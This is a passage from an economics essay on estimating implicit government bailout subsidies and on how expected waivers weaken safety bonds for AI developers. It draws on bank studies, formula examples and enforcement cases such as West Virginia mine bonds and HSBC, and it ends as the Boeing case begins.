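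*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) avoids part of this problem by measuring how sharply the spread rises when a firm becomes riskier. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to care about risk, so the spread should rise less. Doubling the example bank's chance of distress to 4 percent should raise its spread by 120 basis points if lenders expect no rescue, but by only 60 if they think a rescue is as likely as not.

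One study of unsecured American bonds from 1990 to 2020 compared the largest tenth of financial firms with smaller ones. Before 2012, the large firms' spreads responded less to risk. Size made no such difference among non-financial companies, so the ordinary advantages of being big do not explain this well. From 2012 to 2020, after the Dodd-Frank reforms, the difference between large and small financial firms disappeared. According to the IMF, an earlier version of the study estimated that the large firms' borrowing advantage averaged 28 basis points from 1990 to 2010 and peaked above 120 in 2009.

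### Reading the support in a credit rating

Rating agencies often give a bank two grades, one for the bank on its own and one that includes help it might get from a government or parent company. The improvement from the first grade to the second is called the support uplift.

To turn the uplift into money, the IMF first estimated how much of it came from expected government support, allowing for the bank's finances and the government's ability to pay. It then measured how much less interest borrowers with the higher rating had paid over many years. For example, if a bank would be rated BBB on its own but is rated A with support, and A borrowers have typically paid 40 basis points less than BBB borrowers, the bank's advantage is 40 basis points.

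The main advantage of this method is that rating agencies have already separated the bank's own strength from the state's. But the agencies draw on past bailouts and can be slow to react when policy changes. The result also depends heavily on how ratings are converted into interest rates. For the largest American banks, the IMF calculated a subsidy of about $15 billion using an older estimate of how ratings affect interest rates, and $70 billion using a newer one.

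### Comparing default insurance with the bank's own risk

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price works like an insurance premium. That price should fall if investors expect the government to protect lenders. Shareholders normally lose nearly everything when a bank fails, whether or not the government protects its lenders, so the share price mostly reflects the chance of failure.

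The IMF used share prices to calculate what insurance against a bank's default would cost if no government would help, then subtracted the actual price. If the model gives 150 basis points and the insurance sells for 110, the expected rescue accounts for the other 40. Both prices are for the same bank, so any general benefit of size should affect both and cancel out. However, governments gave shareholders some help in 2008, and if investors expect that again, this method will underestimate the subsidy.

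The IMF's estimates for 2013, in basis points, show how far the method matters:

| Banks in | Default-insurance method | Ratings method |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 |
| Japan | 60 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 20 |
| Euro area | 90 | 60 |

The IMF attributed much of the disagreement to slow-moving ratings on one side and, on the other, to market turmoil that distorted share and default insurance prices.

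Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, took a related approach to the largest American banks. They found that, adjusting for insolvency risk, the banks' cost of borrowing from professional investors was roughly 170 percent higher after the crisis than before. Lenders apparently expected to lose far more if one of these banks got into trouble. According to a summary in the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), prices before the crisis implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let the banks' lenders take losses. That chance rose to around 10 percent and eventually to as much as 20 percent, but the average chance of a bailout was still about 87 percent.

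The relative change in the chance that lenders would have to bear their losses is more trustworthy than the estimated chance of a bank rescue, such as the 87 percent figure. In an early version that Duffie described in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, the chance of a bailout fell from 65 percent before Lehman's collapse to about 20 percent afterwards. In the published version, it fell from 95 percent to 87. But in both versions the chance that lenders would bear their losses more than doubled, from 35 to 80 percent in the early one and from 5 to about 13 percent in the published one. The prices roughly determine the ratio of the later chance to the earlier one, but they cannot determine both probabilities, as Berndt and colleagues acknowledged in slides from 2019.

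A newer estimate also points to a decline in bailout expectations. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, used share option prices to estimate how likely investors thought a default was. After 2010 that likelihood fell back towards its old level, yet lenders kept charging more, which suggests that they expected to lose more in any default. Spreads at large American banks ended up 34 basis points higher than before 2008. Falasconi attributes 28 of those points to lower bailout expectations and 18 to weaker bank finances, and estimates that tighter capital rules lowered spreads by 12.

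### Watching prices around an announcement

An event study measures how prices move when investors learn something new about the chance of rescue. The researcher estimates how a bank's shares usually move with the market, uses that to predict their return on the day of the news, and treats any difference between the actual and predicted return as a response to the news. The researcher then compares the result with that of banks the news should not help.

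O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, measured how investors reacted to the comptroller's 1984 statement to Congress about the eleven largest banks. Share prices rose at the banks investors believed were covered and fell at other banks. The effects also varied with a bank's size and solvency. O'Hara and Shaw found that investors had reacted to the policy as the Wall Street Journal described it, which differed slightly from the one the comptroller intended. A government can therefore create an expectation of rescue without meaning to.

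Acharya and colleagues found that in 2008, bond spreads fell more at large financial firms than at small ones after the rescue of Bear Stearns, and rose more at the large firms after Lehman collapsed.

News can also affect prices for more than one reason. When President Obama presented his bank reform bill, the price of default insurance on the largest American banks rose, which the IMF took as a sign that investors expected less government support. When regulators announced that banks would need more capital for each dollar they borrowed, the price fell, because the banks had become less likely to fail. Someone looking only at the direction of the price might conclude that the second reform had made bailouts more likely.

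### Whether the expectation of rescue has declined

The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) combined new calculations with a review of earlier research. It concluded that large banks' borrowing advantage had declined since 2012 but was still at least as big as before the crisis. Of twelve earlier studies that compared the two periods, nine found a larger advantage after the crisis, by 4 to 243 basis points.

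This is consistent with the finding by Berndt and colleagues that investors expected rescue less after the crisis than before it, because the advantage in basis points depends on the chance of distress as well as the chance of rescue. Before 2007 investors thought large banks were extremely safe, so even a near-certain rescue saved the banks little interest. After the crisis investors took the danger more seriously, so a less certain rescue could easily save the banks as much. The chance of rescue is the more useful figure for a safety bond, but it can't be worked out from a borrowing gap alone.

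Studies also disagree about the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Acharya and colleagues found no difference in how large and small firms' spreads reacted to the emergency measures of spring 2020. The Financial Stability Board's four updated studies all found that large banks' advantage had grown, though the change was statistically significant in only two. Several of these tests covered different countries and securities, so I don't think either result settles the matter.

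 Neither sample included a large American or European bank that was close to failing.

In March 2023, depositors fled Credit Suisse. The Swiss authorities had a new resolution procedure but did not use it, according to the Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever*. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS, and the government guaranteed central-bank loans of up to 100 billion Swiss francs and agreed to cover some losses, up to 9 billion. Investors therefore had some reason to think bailouts were still likely after a decade of reform.

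### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Governments sometimes try to prevent such expectations by stating in writing that they do not stand behind a company. The United States tried this for decades with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies with private shareholders that Congress had chartered to buy mortgages from lenders. The companies raised money for these purchases by selling bonds, which by law had to state that the United States did not guarantee them.

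Investors treated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds as nearly as safe as government debt. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* tested how closely credit spreads followed each firm's own risk and found a weaker link for government-sponsored enterprises, which include Fannie and Freddie, than for investment banks. In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie and Freddie and promised them public capital, and their ordinary bondholders did not lose money.

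The printed statement was legally accurate, but investors cared more about what the government would do if two companies at the centre of the housing market were about to default. If an AI developer were just as hard to do without, a clause in its safety bond agreement ruling out public help would probably have as little effect on investors. The same goes for Altman's statement that OpenAI does not want guarantees and Sacks's statement that there will be no bailout.

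### What could be measured for AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for a frontier AI developer, though some of the necessary prices exist. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes an industry that pays for data centres with corporate bonds, private loans and asset-backed securities, and reports significant volumes of credit default swaps.

Data-centre companies' bonds may be a better measure of expected rescue than the developers' own. Suppose two similar data centres have equal debts and leases of the same length, but one has a tenant whose models the army depends on and the other has a tenant with similar finances and no government work. If lenders charge the first owner less, they may expect the government to keep that owner's tenant in business. There are only a handful of such bonds, though, so one unusual lease could produce the whole difference.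 Many of the loans are also private, so outsiders never see the interest rate.

Expectations of a government rescue are harder to measure when a developer has a wealthy parent or partner. Lenders to Google's parent company can rely on its advertising profits, so a low interest rate on its debt is almost no evidence that they expect the government to rescue its AI laboratory. Even independent developers have rich backers. Ramzanali notes that the largest AI, cloud and chip companies all own parts of one another, and a lender might be counting on one of them to step in. Credit ratings could help, because some agencies disclose where they expect support to come from. The IMF mentions that Fitch states whether a bank's support would come from its government or its parent.

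The price of default insurance can be compared with share prices in any industry, provided that both trade. *How Much Would It Cost to Guarantee Debt for All Publicly Traded US Corporations*, for example, applies option pricing to companies of every kind from 1971 to 2022. But growth prospects make the method less reliable for AI. A developer's shares may be valuable because of a small chance of enormous profits, which doesn't benefit a lender who can only collect interest. A model that treated the high share price as a sign of safety would underestimate the fair price of insurance, and so miss some or all of the subsidy.

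In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, worth $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board, according to S&P Global (2025). A researcher could compare each rating agency's reports on the chipmaker from before and after the deal. A wider gap between Intel's grade on its own and its grade with government support would be evidence that the agency expected more rescue. A better overall grade would not be enough, since $8.9 billion makes any company somewhat safer. President Trump suggested that he would seek similar deals with other companies, so the same comparison may become possible for an AI developer.

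An event study could use the controversy over Friar's remark in November 2025. If investors believed that a federal backstop was coming, the bonds of OpenAI's data-centre partners should have risen on the day she mentioned it and fallen when Sacks ruled it out, compared with the bonds of similar companies that did not depend on OpenAI. Two days of prices from a volatile market would give a fragile result, but the test would be easy to run.

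### From a borrowing gap to an annual subsidy

Suppose a developer owes $40 billion at 5.9 percent interest, while companies of equal risk pay 6.5 percent, a gap of 60 basis points. A cloud company has guaranteed part of the developer's debt, and similar private guarantees usually save a borrower about 20 basis points. The remaining 40 basis points might come from expected public support, which on $40 billion would be a subsidy of $160 million a year. Without the correction for the private guarantee, the estimate would have been $240 million.

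The same figures give a rough estimate of the chance of a rescue. If the Treasury pays 4.5 percent, the developer's spread is 140 basis points, compared with 180 without public support. Lenders therefore expect the government to cover about 22 percent (40/180) of their losses. If a rescue would repay them in full, they are acting as if the chance of a rescue were about 22 percent.

Subtracting the $160 million from the developer's safety bond would be a mistake, because the developer saves that money every year whether it keeps its promises or breaks them. The saving also doesn't directly show what the government would do after a breach. The 22 percent is the chance that the government would rescue lenders if the developer could not pay its debts, which is different from the chance of a waiver. A healthy developer with no borrowing advantage could still expect a waiver.

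Share prices are unlikely to fill that gap. If a developer is worth $500 billion, an ordinary daily movement of 1 percent changes its value by $5 billion, which would hide any effect of investors' hopes of recovering a $50 million deposit. The effect of a forfeiture of several billion dollars might be visible, but the finding of breach would be announced on the same day and could frighten investors for other reasons.

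### What a surety's fee could reveal

If developers had to post safety bonds, the fees sureties charged would come much closer to measuring an expected waiver. A regulator could ask a surety to price two versions of the same $50 million bond, one where an independent accident fund collects the money and nobody can cancel the debt, and one where a minister can cancel it.

Suppose the surety quotes $1 million for the first contract and $700,000 for the second, and $200,000 of each quote covers paperwork and monitoring. The part of the fee that covers the risk of paying out falls from $800,000 to $500,000. If nothing else differs between the contracts, the surety expects the minister to cancel about three in eight payments. Several quotes would be better than one, because a single surety might misjudge the minister.

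Neither quote would reflect the chance that a government rescue later repays the developer for what it lost on the bond, because the surety would already have recovered its money from the developer before any rescue.

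## Calculating what the bond still deters

Whether a bond deters a breach depends on what the developer would gain from the breach and how much it expects to lose. A short formula brings waivers and refunds into that comparison:

d × q × (1 − r) × B ≥ g

The bond deters a breach if the developer's expected loss, d × q × (1 − r) × B, is at least as large as g, its gain from breaking its promise. Here B is the bond, d is the chance that someone proves the breach, and q is the chance that the state then collects. If the state collects, r is the share of the bond that the developer gets back through a rescue.

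### A $4 billion bond

Suppose a developer has promised not to use a new model inside the company until an outside laboratory has tested it. Using the model early would be worth $1 billion to the developer because it would speed up its research. Outsiders can't easily see inside the company, so there is only an even chance that anyone proves the breach. The bond is $4 billion. These numbers and those in the examples that follow are invented, and nobody appears to have measured q or r for a real developer.

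If the state always collects and never refunds anything, the expected loss is half of $4 billion, or $2 billion. That is twice the gain from breaking the promise, so the developer keeps it. If the developer instead thinks the state has only a 40 percent chance of collecting and would later refund a quarter of the money, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 × $4 billion, or $0.6 billion. The developer would then net $0.4 billion on average by breaking its promise, so the bond does not deter it.

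The possibility of a waiver weakens the bond's deterrent effect more than the refund does. If the government had a 40 percent chance of collecting the bond and refunded nothing, the developer's expected loss would be $0.8 billion, which is too little to deter it. If the government were certain to collect but refunded a quarter, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, which would still be enough.

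Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate in each case. A founder who thinks the chance of getting caught is 20 percent expects to lose only $0.8 billion, even if collection is certain. Trout lists overconfidence among the likely problems of a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, so many founders may underestimate their chance of getting caught.

The true chance of proof may also be lower than it looks if the people checking the developer use AI themselves. *Three Ceilings* (2026) analyses experts who pledge to compensate clients if their AI-assisted work is wrong. A checker who relies on the same underlying model as the expert will tend to miss the same errors. If the checker could otherwise prove half of all failures, but 40 percent of failures come from blind spots the checker and expert share, the chance of proof drops to 30 percent. A laboratory that tested a developer's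 model with tools built on that model could miss failures for the same reason.

The refund share r reflects a soft budget constraint. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can expect somebody else to cover its losses, and a hard one if it must cover them itself or close. The economist János Kornai developed the idea by studying socialist economies, where the state kept loss-making firms in business. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, describe how it is also widely used to study market economies. A firm with a soft budget constraint has a reason to shift effort from avoiding losses to winning help. The developer above would gain $1 billion if its lobbying persuaded officials to refund half of a $4 billion forfeiture instead of a quarter.

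### When a bigger bond deters less

If q and r stayed at 40 and 25 percent whatever the size of the bond, a regulator could fix the problem by requiring about $6.7 billion. But a bigger forfeiture does more harm to the developer, and officials who need its services may be less willing to collect it.

Suppose the chance of collection falls steadily as the bond grows, so that q = 1 − B/10, with B in billions of dollars. The state would then have a 90 percent chance of collecting a $1 billion bond and no chance of collecting $10 billion. The developer's expected loss, again with an even chance of proof, would be:

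| Bond | Chance of collection | Expected loss, no refund | Expected loss, a quarter refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 90% | $0.45 billion | $0.34 billion |
| $3 billion | 70% | $1.05 billion | $0.79 billion |
| $5 billion | 50% | $1.25 billion | $0.94 billion |
| $7 billion | 30% | $1.05 billion | $0.79 billion |
| $9 billion | 10% | $0.45 billion | $0.34 billion |

Without a refund, only bonds between about $2.8 billion and $7.2 billion deter a breach worth $1 billion. A $9 billion bond deters no better than a $1 billion one. If the developer expects to get a quarter of the money back, no bond deters the breach.

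A regulator in that position would do better to improve detection. Raising the chance of proof from 50 to 60 percent would make bonds between about $3.3 billion and $6.7 billion work again, even with the refund.

The straight line is only a convenient assumption. In practice q, the chance of collection, might barely change until the forfeiture threatened the developer's solvency, and then collapse. A bigger bond deters less only if the chance of collection falls by a larger factor than the bond grows. If doubling the bond cuts that chance by a third, the developer still expects to lose more.

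Courts may also limit the size of a bond. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, studies the same kind of expert pledge and cites a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling. It held that a contractual sum is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the contract performed. The pledge must also be within the expert's means. *Three Ceilings* derives the condition under which no pledge meets all these requirements. For instance, if clients can prove only half of failures, a pledge must be twice the client's loss to compensate them on average, so no pledge can work where courts enforce at most 1.5 times that loss. The penalty rule concerns contracts, so it matters more for a bond that a developer agrees to than for one that a statute imposes. Public safety is also a very large legitimate interest, so the rule may allow a large bond.

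### What the state weighs when payment falls due

Once someone has proved a breach, the state can be expected to collect the bond if keeping its word matters more to it than the strategic loss. That loss is the harm the state itself would suffer from collecting, such as a delayed military project.

At this point, the state gains less from keeping its word than it did when it first demanded the bond. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the paper that made time inconsistency a central idea in economics, explains why. It uses the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses are standing, protecting them will be sensible, so they build the houses and the army's engineers then build the dams.

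Kydland and Prescott prove the point with a two-period model. An official who chooses a policy in the second period takes what people did in the first as given, and so ignores how expecting a different policy would have changed their behavior. Likewise, collecting a bond cannot deter a breach that has already happened. The problem arises even for an official who gives full weight to the future.

The other example is more encouraging. Once somebody has invented a drug, letting everyone copy it would be most efficient, yet hardly anyone proposes cancelling patents as soon as the inventions exist. People treat patent length as a rule to settle in advance, which suggests that governments can sometimes resist the temptation to break such promises.

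The state's choice can also explain why q might fall as the bond grows. Suppose each $1 billion forfeited costs the state $0.3 billion in delay and disruption, so collecting $4 billion costs it $1.2 billion. The developer doesn't know how highly officials value keeping their word, and considers every value from zero to $3 billion equally likely. The chance that the value exceeds $1.2 billion, and so that the state collects, is 60 percent. The same calculation for other bonds gives q = 1 − B/10, the line used above.

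Changing the state's position changes the line. With a quarter of the money refunded, no bond deterred the breach in the original case, but some do in each of these:

| Change | Chance of collection | Bonds that deter |
|---|---|---|
| A tested rival supplier halves the strategic loss | 1 − B/20 | $3.2 to $16.8 billion |
| Keeping its word could be worth up to $6 billion to the state | 1 − B/20 | $3.2 to $16.8 billion |
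| The money is on deposit, and returning it would cost officials $0.6 billion in legal trouble and criticism | 1.2 − B/10, up to 1 | $2.9 to $9.1 billion |

A state has more reason to keep its word when it will have to enforce many more promises, because each developer watching the case may later face a similar choice. Repeated dealings with a single developer can have the opposite effect, because a ministry that expects to buy from the same company for ten years has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

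A deposit makes leniency a deliberate act, and it may also reduce the strategic loss from collecting the bond, because the developer has already been operating without the money and will not have to raise it suddenly. This advantage is smaller if the developer borrowed the deposit and was counting on its return to repay the lender.

The developer can also benefit by making forfeiture more expensive for the state. If it works its model so deeply into military systems that each $1 billion forfeited costs the state $0.6 billion, q becomes 1 − B/5, and no bond would deter the breach, even without a refund. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2014), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, find a similar problem in a model of international prosecutions. The International Criminal Court made it harder for governments to go back on a promise to punish dictators, which deters some war crimes. But if a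 dictator behaves so badly that leaving him in power would be worse than breaking the promise, other governments still offer him an amnesty to get him out, so the worst offender may escape punishment. A developer that means to break a safety commitment similarly has a reason to make itself hard to replace first.

### What other developers learn from one waiver

Developers can't see how much officials value keeping their word, so they have to infer it from past decisions. *Optimal Regulation without Commitment* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2019) models firms that are unsure whether they face a regulator who will always enforce the rules or one who may give in later.

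Suppose developers think there is a 40 percent chance that officials are tough and always collect, and a 60 percent chance that they are soft and collect a quarter of the time. The overall chance of collection is then 55 percent, and the expected loss on a $4 billion bond without refunds is $1.1 billion, just enough to deter.

Then officials waive one developer's bond. Tough officials would never have done that, so every other developer now knows these officials are soft. For each developer, the chance of collection falls to 25 percent and the expected loss to $0.5 billion, so the outstanding bonds are now too small to deter them.

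Collecting the first bond would have helped less than waiving it hurt. Because soft officials sometimes collect too, developers would have raised their estimate of the chance that the officials are tough from 40 to only about 73 percent. The chance of collection would have risen from 55 to about 80 percent.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) applies the same reasoning to central banks. A bailout reveals that the central bank is soft, so banks take more risk, which leads to larger bailouts later. Even a soft central bank wants to avoid this, so it hesitates before the first rescue. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2009) goes further and assumes that after one bailout, everybody expects the government to bail firms out forever. This simplifying assumption is surely too strong, since a new government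 or a changed law can restore some doubt.

All of this depends on other developers finding out that a bond was waived. If officials can waive it in secret, they keep their reputation for toughness unless someone leaks the decision, so they have less to lose by being lenient. In theory, then, governments have a clear motive to be lenient quietly, but only the historical record can show how they have behaved when such payments fell due.

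### Breaking the same promise together

Officials' reluctance to punish every developer at once can tempt developers to break a promise. Farhi and Tirole's main result explains why banks took similar risks to one another before 2008. A central bank rescues banks largely by cutting interest rates, which affects the whole economy. Some of the harm is about the same whether the cut saves two banks or fifty, so a cut is worthwhile only when many banks are in trouble. A bank that gets into trouble alone can expect no help, so banks want to lose money when other banks do. A cautious bank also earns less than its rivals while they gamble. Breaking large banks into smaller ones would not help in this model, because the small banks would still take the same risk together.

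A waiver works differently, since officials can grant it to one company without affecting the others. But rival suppliers can create a similar temptation. Suppose there are three developers, each with a $4 billion bond. If only one breaks its promise, the army can turn to the other two, and the state has an 80 percent chance of collecting. The offender's expected loss is $1.6 billion, more than its $1 billion gain. If all three break the promise, the army has no honest supplier to turn to and collecting would strain all of them at once, so the chance of collection drops to 30 percent. Each then expects to lose only $0.6 billion. The same bond can therefore deter cheating while developers expect one another to comply, but stop deterring it once they suspect that the others are cheating.

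A developer can also profit from being the only honest one. Farhi and Tirole describe earlier work by Acharya and Yorulmazer, in which a bank that survives can buy a failed rival cheaply. This gives banks a reason to take different risks from their rivals, unless the bailout for failing together is worth more. In the same research, paying a sound bank to take over a failed one does about as much good in a crisis as a bailout, and gives banks less reason to fail together. A government that feared losing an AI service could similarly pay an honest developer to take over the contract instead of forgiving the one that broke its promise.

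### A hostage the holder does not want to harm

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, compares a bond with a hostage. Before a supplier builds special equipment for one buyer's orders, the buyer hands over something valuable that it will lose if it cancels. If the hostage is money, the supplier may be too keen to keep it. The supplier might provoke the buyer into a breach, exaggerate how much it has spent on the equipment, or exploit gaps in the contract to demand more. Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one, whom the captor will be less tempted to keep. Parisi (2017) distinguishes a hostage, which matters to the giver but is worth little to the holder, from collateral, which is worth about the same to both.

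When the government needs the developer, the holder is more likely to be too reluctant to take the bond. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal to guarantee his father John's good behaviour. John broke the agreement anyway. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had another son and the means to make more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill him. In the formula, q was close to zero, and B was smaller than Stephen had thought because John was willing to risk his son.

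Williamson's advice should therefore probably be reversed for such a developer, so that whoever collects the bond wants the money. An accident fund with victims to pay would want it more than a ministry waiting for the developer's next model. Chari and Kehoe give another reason to keep the decision away from the government. In their model, private creditors are less tempted than the government to let a failing firm off, because they consider only their own deal, while the government also counts the harm to other companies when a bankrupt firm has to sell its assets in a hurry.

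A fund that wants the money has a reason to allege breaches that never happened, which revives Williamson's original worry. Someone other than the fund then has to decide whether the developer broke its promise.

### A surety that expects a rescue

A surety seems to avoid much of this, because it should charge careless developers more and monitor all developers. Expected rescues can undo both effects.

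Suppose a surety guarantees the $4 billion bond for a year, with a 5 percent chance that someone proves a breach. If the surety pays, it can seek repayment from the developer, but there is a 50 percent chance that the developer cannot repay any of it. Without a rescue, the surety expects to lose 0.05 × 0.5 × $4 billion, or $100 million, so it has to charge at least that much.

Now suppose the surety thinks the state has only a 40 percent chance of collecting. Its expected loss falls to $40 million. Suppose it also expects the government to keep the developer solvent in half the cases where the developer could not otherwise repay the surety. The expected loss is then $20 million, and a competitive surety will charge about that, plus its costs.

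Monitoring becomes a bad investment for the same reason. Suppose a team of inspectors would cost $30 million a year and halve the chance of a breach. When the surety expected to lose $100 million, the inspectors saved it $50 million. Now they would save it only $10 million, so it doesn't hire them. The developer also has less reason to take precautions itself. Halving the risk would once have cut its fee by $50 million, but would now cut it by only $10 million.

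The accident fund and taxpayers bear the other $80 million of expected loss. The fund goes without money the state should have collected, and taxpayers pay to keep the developer solvent, which lets it repay the surety. On paper a private surety still backs the whole $4 billion, but the public has taken over most of its risk without charging for it, which makes the posted stake an implicit public guarantee.

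There is some evidence that public support makes insurers less careful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government created a programme to share insurers' losses from terrorism, and it charges them afterwards at an essentially flat rate. Trout cites a study that compared this programme with similar ones in other rich countries and found signs of moral hazard among the American insurers. But the programme also led private insurers to offer more cover than they otherwise would have, which was one of its aims. Public support can bring a surety into the market and still leave it careless, so a regulator would need to check what the surety does as well as whether it has signed the bond.

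### Reputation and managers' own losses

A developer found to have broken a safety commitment may lose customers, staff and investors whether or not it forfeits any of the bond. Defenders of a weak bond can reasonably argue that the formula leaves out these losses.

Including reputational loss easily changes the result. In the example where the bond failed to deter, the expected loss of $0.6 billion was $0.4 billion less than the gain. With an even chance of proof, a reputational loss of $0.8 billion would make up the difference. That is less than 0.2 percent of the value of a company worth $500 billion.

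If a proven breach would cost the company $2 billion in lost business, however, that loss alone would deter a breach, and nobody would need a bond. The disagreement is over how much customers and investors care. Trout argues that markets punish companies most reliably for harming their own customers, and much less reliably for catastrophic accidents that hurt strangers. A business that uses a model to write software may not mind that its supplier skipped a test for biological weapons, and some investors may be pleased that the next model will arrive sooner.

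An executive can have a personal reason to delay a release even if the state is certain to waive the company's bond. Suppose releasing early would breach the bond's terms but earn the executive a $5 million bonus. There is a 50 percent chance that someone proves the breach. If that happens, there is a 60 percent chance that the board dismisses the executive, who would then lose $20 million in future pay. The executive's expected loss is $6 million, which is more than the bonus.

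Chari and Kehoe's model centres on this kind of loss. Owners can't see how hard a manager works, so they agree in advance to let the firm go bankrupt if results are bad, although bankruptcy wastes money. The manager works harder to avoid the stigma and the loss of the job. A bailout prevents the waste, but managers who expect one have much less reason to work hard. Personal losses therefore deter a manager only if rescuing the firm doesn't spare the manager too. If officials waive the bond and announce that the breach was technical, the board may see little reason to dismiss anyone. If the chance of dismissal is 20 percent, the executive expects to lose $2 million and takes the bonus.

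Owners might also be careful because a bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this can make a firm take more care than is efficient if the main threat to its survival is having to pay for an accident. If the main threat is that the business doesn't earn enough, the firm takes too little care, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins, which fits the model, though a shortage of money could also explain it. A developer that will run out of cash unless it releases its next AI model early is in much the same position as these firms. Its managers may accept a serious risk to its reputation and their own jobs, because they expect to lose both anyway if the company closes.

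## Checking what governments did when a penalty fell due from a firm they needed

Governments have often had to decide whether to enforce a penalty against a company they relied on. These decisions offer some evidence about q, the chance that officials will collect, which nobody can look up directly. The seven cases here involve a coal company, a bank, an aircraft maker, a chipmaker, a power company, an oil company and an AI developer. The relevant facts in each are what the company stood to lose, what triggered the loss, how much the government collected, what the company received, and who decided and why. The reasons need the most care, because a government can let a company off for reasons unrelated to needing it.

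### ERP's mine bonds

West Virginia requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, and each company posts a bond that it loses if it fails to do so. When a company forfeits its mining permit, the state's Special Reclamation Funds pay for the cleanup, according to an audit for the West Virginia Legislature. Taxes on coal mining finance the funds.

On March 20, 2020, a coal company called ERP Environmental Fund laid off all its workers and managers and abandoned its mines, according to Coal Age's *WVDEP Files Suit Against ERP Environmental Fund*. It held more than 100 permits and had accumulated 160 environmental violations, according to Greenwire's *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program* (2021). Cleaning up would cost about $230 million, and ERP's bonds came to $115 million, in the figures that the law firm Jackson Kelly took from a later lawsuit for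 *New Suit Claims WVDEP Failed to Inform OSM*. (Coal Age puts the bonds at about $125 million.)

The breach was clear. The state's environment department could have revoked the permits and collected every bond, but it called that step "drastic", according to Patterson, a reporter for West Virginia Public Broadcasting. It instead asked a court to put ERP under a receiver, an outside manager who would run the sites and start the cleanup. The surety, Indemnity National Insurance, agreed to give the receiver $1 million for the first 90 days, less than 1 percent of what it had guaranteed. A state judge appointed the receiver.

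Part of the department's reasoning was that revoking the permits risked "financially overwhelming" the state's reclamation fund, according to court filings quoted in DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020). The West Virginia Highlands Conservancy, an environmental group, says the department also feared that collecting all the bonds at once might overwhelm the insurers. The Conservancy is not a neutral source, since it was in a legal dispute over the state's mine programme, but the fear is plausible. Researchers at West Virginia University found that Indemnity National held 66.9 percent of all the surety bonds in the state. If one large claim had ruined the company, hundreds of other promises to clean up mines might have become worthless.

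The state needed ERP's surety and needed its own fund to survive, but nobody needed ERP itself. ERP's owners don't seem to have gained much from the state's restraint, since a receiver took over their mines. The surety benefited most, because at least for a while it kept money it would otherwise have owed.

The receivership had some practical merit. By the end of 2020, another company, Panther Creek Mining, had taken over ten of ERP's permits, according to a list from the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection. The fund is less likely to have to cover the cleanup of a mine whose owner is still in business. But cleanup costs still exceeded the money available by $114 million to $229 million, depending on how much of the bonds the state could collect, according to Mining Connection.

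A regulator of AI developers could easily repeat West Virginia's mistake. Few insurers could guarantee a bond of several billion dollars, so one or two might end up backing every developer. Officials willing to punish any single developer might then hesitate to collect the bond from its insurer.

### HSBC's prosecution

In December 2012 American prosecutors agreed not to try HSBC, the British bank, over failures that let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through it and let sanctioned countries use the US financial system. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed charges but would drop them if the bank kept its promises. They dropped the charges in 2017.

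The payment was a record for a bank at the time, but it equalled only about five weeks of HSBC's pre-tax profit for 2012. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said when he announced the deal that if HSBC had been charged, it would almost certainly have lost its American banking licence and the banking system would have been destabilised.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, is the fullest account of the decision. The staff found that the department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, and that the department's leaders overruled it because they feared for the financial system. The staff were writing about a Democratic administration in an election year, and the committee never formally adopted their report. But they relied on internal government documents, and their findings match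 what Breuer had said in public.

British officials had also lobbied for the bank. OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, says in *United States* (2016) that George Osborne, then the chancellor, wrote to the heads of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury, and that officials warned of "financial calamity". OCCRP concludes that the British intervention succeeded. The letters may have mattered less than that suggests, because the Justice Department had its own reasons to worry about a large bank.

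In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some institutions had an "inhibiting influence" on prosecutors. He later said people had misread this to mean that some banks were too big to jail, according to Cayman Compass' *HSBC avoided criminal charges over fears of 'systemic risk'*.

The officials collected the money from HSBC but did not pursue a conviction, which they thought could close the bank. They may have overestimated that danger, since Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to a tax crime in 2014 and kept its licences. The HSBC case is still unusually strong evidence about motive, because the people who made the decision said they had spared the bank to protect the financial system.

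### Boeing's broken agreement

Boeing's case is closer to a safety bond because prosecutors had to decide how to respond after finding that the company had broken a promise.

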